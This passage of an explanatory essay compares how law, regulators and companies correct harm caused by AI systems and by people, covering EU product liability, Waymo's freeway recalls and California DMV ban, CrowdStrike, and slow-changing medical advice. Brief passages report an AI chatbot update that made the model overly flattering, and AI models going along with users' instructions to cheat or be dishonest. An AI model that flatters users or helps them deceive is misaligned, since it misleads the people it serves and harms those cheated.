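The European Union is making it easier for victims to win compensation. Its new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove the defect, a court may presume it.

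Lawsuits work poorly for the small, dispersed losses that Carlini expects, because hardly anyone will sue over $5. Some countries let customers sue as a group, though companies often write contracts that rule this out.

Human wrongdoers also often escape punishment. A study of 1984 New York hospital records found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, such as conscience and the opinion of their colleagues. A company's employees have consciences too, but they may never meet the people their product injures.

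Public anger may partly make up for this. Malik cites research in which customers reacted more angrily to failures of self-service machines than to employees' failures, and empathy did not soften their reaction to the machines. An operator may therefore lose more business over an accident than a firm with a careless employee would. Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes each ended after a single crash, whereas no taxi company would close because one of its drivers hit a pedestrian.

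### The reasonable driver

Courts usually decide whether a person was careless by asking what a reasonable person would have done. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that courts should use a similar test for AI that does a person's job more safely. Manufacturers can currently be liable for a defective product even if they took every reasonable precaution, which Abbott thinks discourages them from replacing dangerous human drivers with safer machines. Once the machines are clearly safer and widely available, he would hold human drivers to the machines' standard.

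William Widen and Philip Koopman, a law professor and an engineer who study automated vehicles, would also apply the standard of a human driver, but to help victims. They propose that a "computer driver" should owe the same duty of care as a person, and that its manufacturer should pay if it breaches that duty. Someone hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light would then have to prove only that it ran the light. Under ordinary product liability law, the victim might need expensive experts to find the fault in the software.

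The choice matters because AI can be safer than people overall and still do things that no careful person would do. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but some have driven past cones into closed lanes. If a car injured someone there, Waymo would be at fault under the reasonable-driver test, even though a comparison of crash rates would count in its favour.

Crash rates are a better basis than individual acts for deciding whether to allow robotaxis on the road, because they show how many people get hurt. For compensation, judging the individual act seems fairer, since a road worker hit in a closed lane is no better off because other people were spared. A company that really has few crashes can also afford to pay for those it causes.

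### Licences and fines

Traffic law took some time to cover cars that have no driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because there was nobody to give it to. Since July 2026, officers in California can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

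The department's strongest tool is the company's permit. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV imposed November's freeway ban by restricting Waymo's deployment permit. Suspending one careless driver's licence leaves thousands of equally careless drivers on the road, but this order removed every driverless Waymo from California's freeways at once. It covered even cars that had never entered a construction zone, which makes sense because they share the software.

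The ban also puts pressure on the people who can fix the problem. Popa reports that the ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo still makes more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, so it loses some business but can keep operating.

### The same fault, three times in one year

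Waymo's freeway incidents show what happens when a company tries to correct a whole fleet at once. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) contains Waymo's own account of the first two rounds, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the third.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
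| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes to how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation receives corrected software |
| From 25 June | Waymo gradually returns to freeways |
| 1 October – 9 November | Cars are involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents |
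| November | Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere and recalls 4,488 vehicles |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the update took 13 days. It made the cars better at recognising construction zones, stopped them from giving other freeway hazards too much priority, and slowed them down when they detected a possible construction zone. An employer could not retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks and be sure that they had all learned the same thing.

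Waymo sometimes reacts even faster. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April, and the company changed how its fleet operated the same day. When a human driver gets into trouble in a flood, most other drivers never hear about it.

But an update also carries its designers' mistakes to every car. By autumn, every car had the corrected software, and cars were driving into closed lanes again. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 new incidents. By the end of November it had no lasting solution, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. A second recall, filed on the same day, covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had already fixed the software for that problem.

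The June update may still have helped. Seven cars had entered closed lanes on a single day in May, compared with 11 incidents over about six weeks in autumn, when Waymo may have been driving more on freeways. Without the mileage for both periods, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell. The DMV acted because the problem had returned "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions".

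An update can also cause the failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

### How long a profession keeps a bad habit

Professions correct themselves much more slowly. For decades, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared a baby on its back might choke on vomit. In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the old research and concluded that by 1970 it had shown the practice was probably dangerous. The advice did not change widely until around 1990. After campaigns told parents to put babies on their backs, sudden infant deaths in Britain fell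 by more than half within a few years.

Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a proper review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. If an AI system had been giving the advice, its developer could have changed it everywhere within days of learning of the danger.

But most of the 20-year delay occurred because nobody had put the evidence together, and faster updates don't help with a fault nobody has noticed. AI might have found the pattern in the research sooner, or it might have repeated the advice in the books it was trained on.

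The owner of the system must also want to repair it. The Australian government kept using Robodebt for years after tribunal members began ruling against its method. Customers can also resist a repair. In April 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o too flattering and then corrected it. The company replaced the model in August but restored it for paying users within days because many of them missed it.

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot fix the copies people already have. They can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. In this respect, a downloadable model is harder to correct than a profession, because a profession's members eventually retire.

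### What better design and law could change

Developers could narrow the gap in refusals most easily for petty dishonesty, where models seem to have had little training. They could also change how people give instructions. Köbis and colleagues advise against tools that let users claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an order, such as the profit dial. A company that has to write down "report a six every time" is less likely to give that instruction, and leaves evidence if it does. The researchers also recommend making it easy for people to do the task themselves, which 74 percent of participants said they would prefer next time.

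Getting AI to report crimes, as a human whistleblower might, is harder. A system that wrongly reported one conversation in 100,000 would accuse 10,000 innocent people in a billion conversations. Alerting a trained person inside the company first would reduce these mistakes, but would be useless if the company itself were the wrongdoer.

Reviewers would catch more errors if they decided on their own answer before seeing the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept an AI's wrong advice under this and similar measures than when they were simply shown its explanation. Participants disliked the measures that worked best, and a firm that bought AI to save time may not want its staff to work out the answer themselves first.

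The law can remove much of the difference in who pays for harm caused by people and by AI. Compulsory insurance and liability without proof of carelessness would give companies a financial reason to prevent accidents, even though punishment cannot deter the machine itself. This works for a robotaxi operator with a permit and a bank account, but not for an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model, although he can still go to prison if the police find him.

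Operators could make repairs safer by trying each update on a small part of the fleet first. That would have limited the CrowdStrike failure to far fewer computers. It might not have exposed Waymo's problem, which reappeared months after the update. To catch rare faults, a regulator would need either many more miles of supervised driving or tests in realistic construction zones that the company had not seen.

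No design can both keep all the benefits of identical copies and remove the risk that they fail together. An operator could run several independently written programs, so that one mistake would affect only some of its cars. But it would then have to find and correct faults in each program separately, and would lose some of the speed that let Waymo update 3,871 cars in 13 days.
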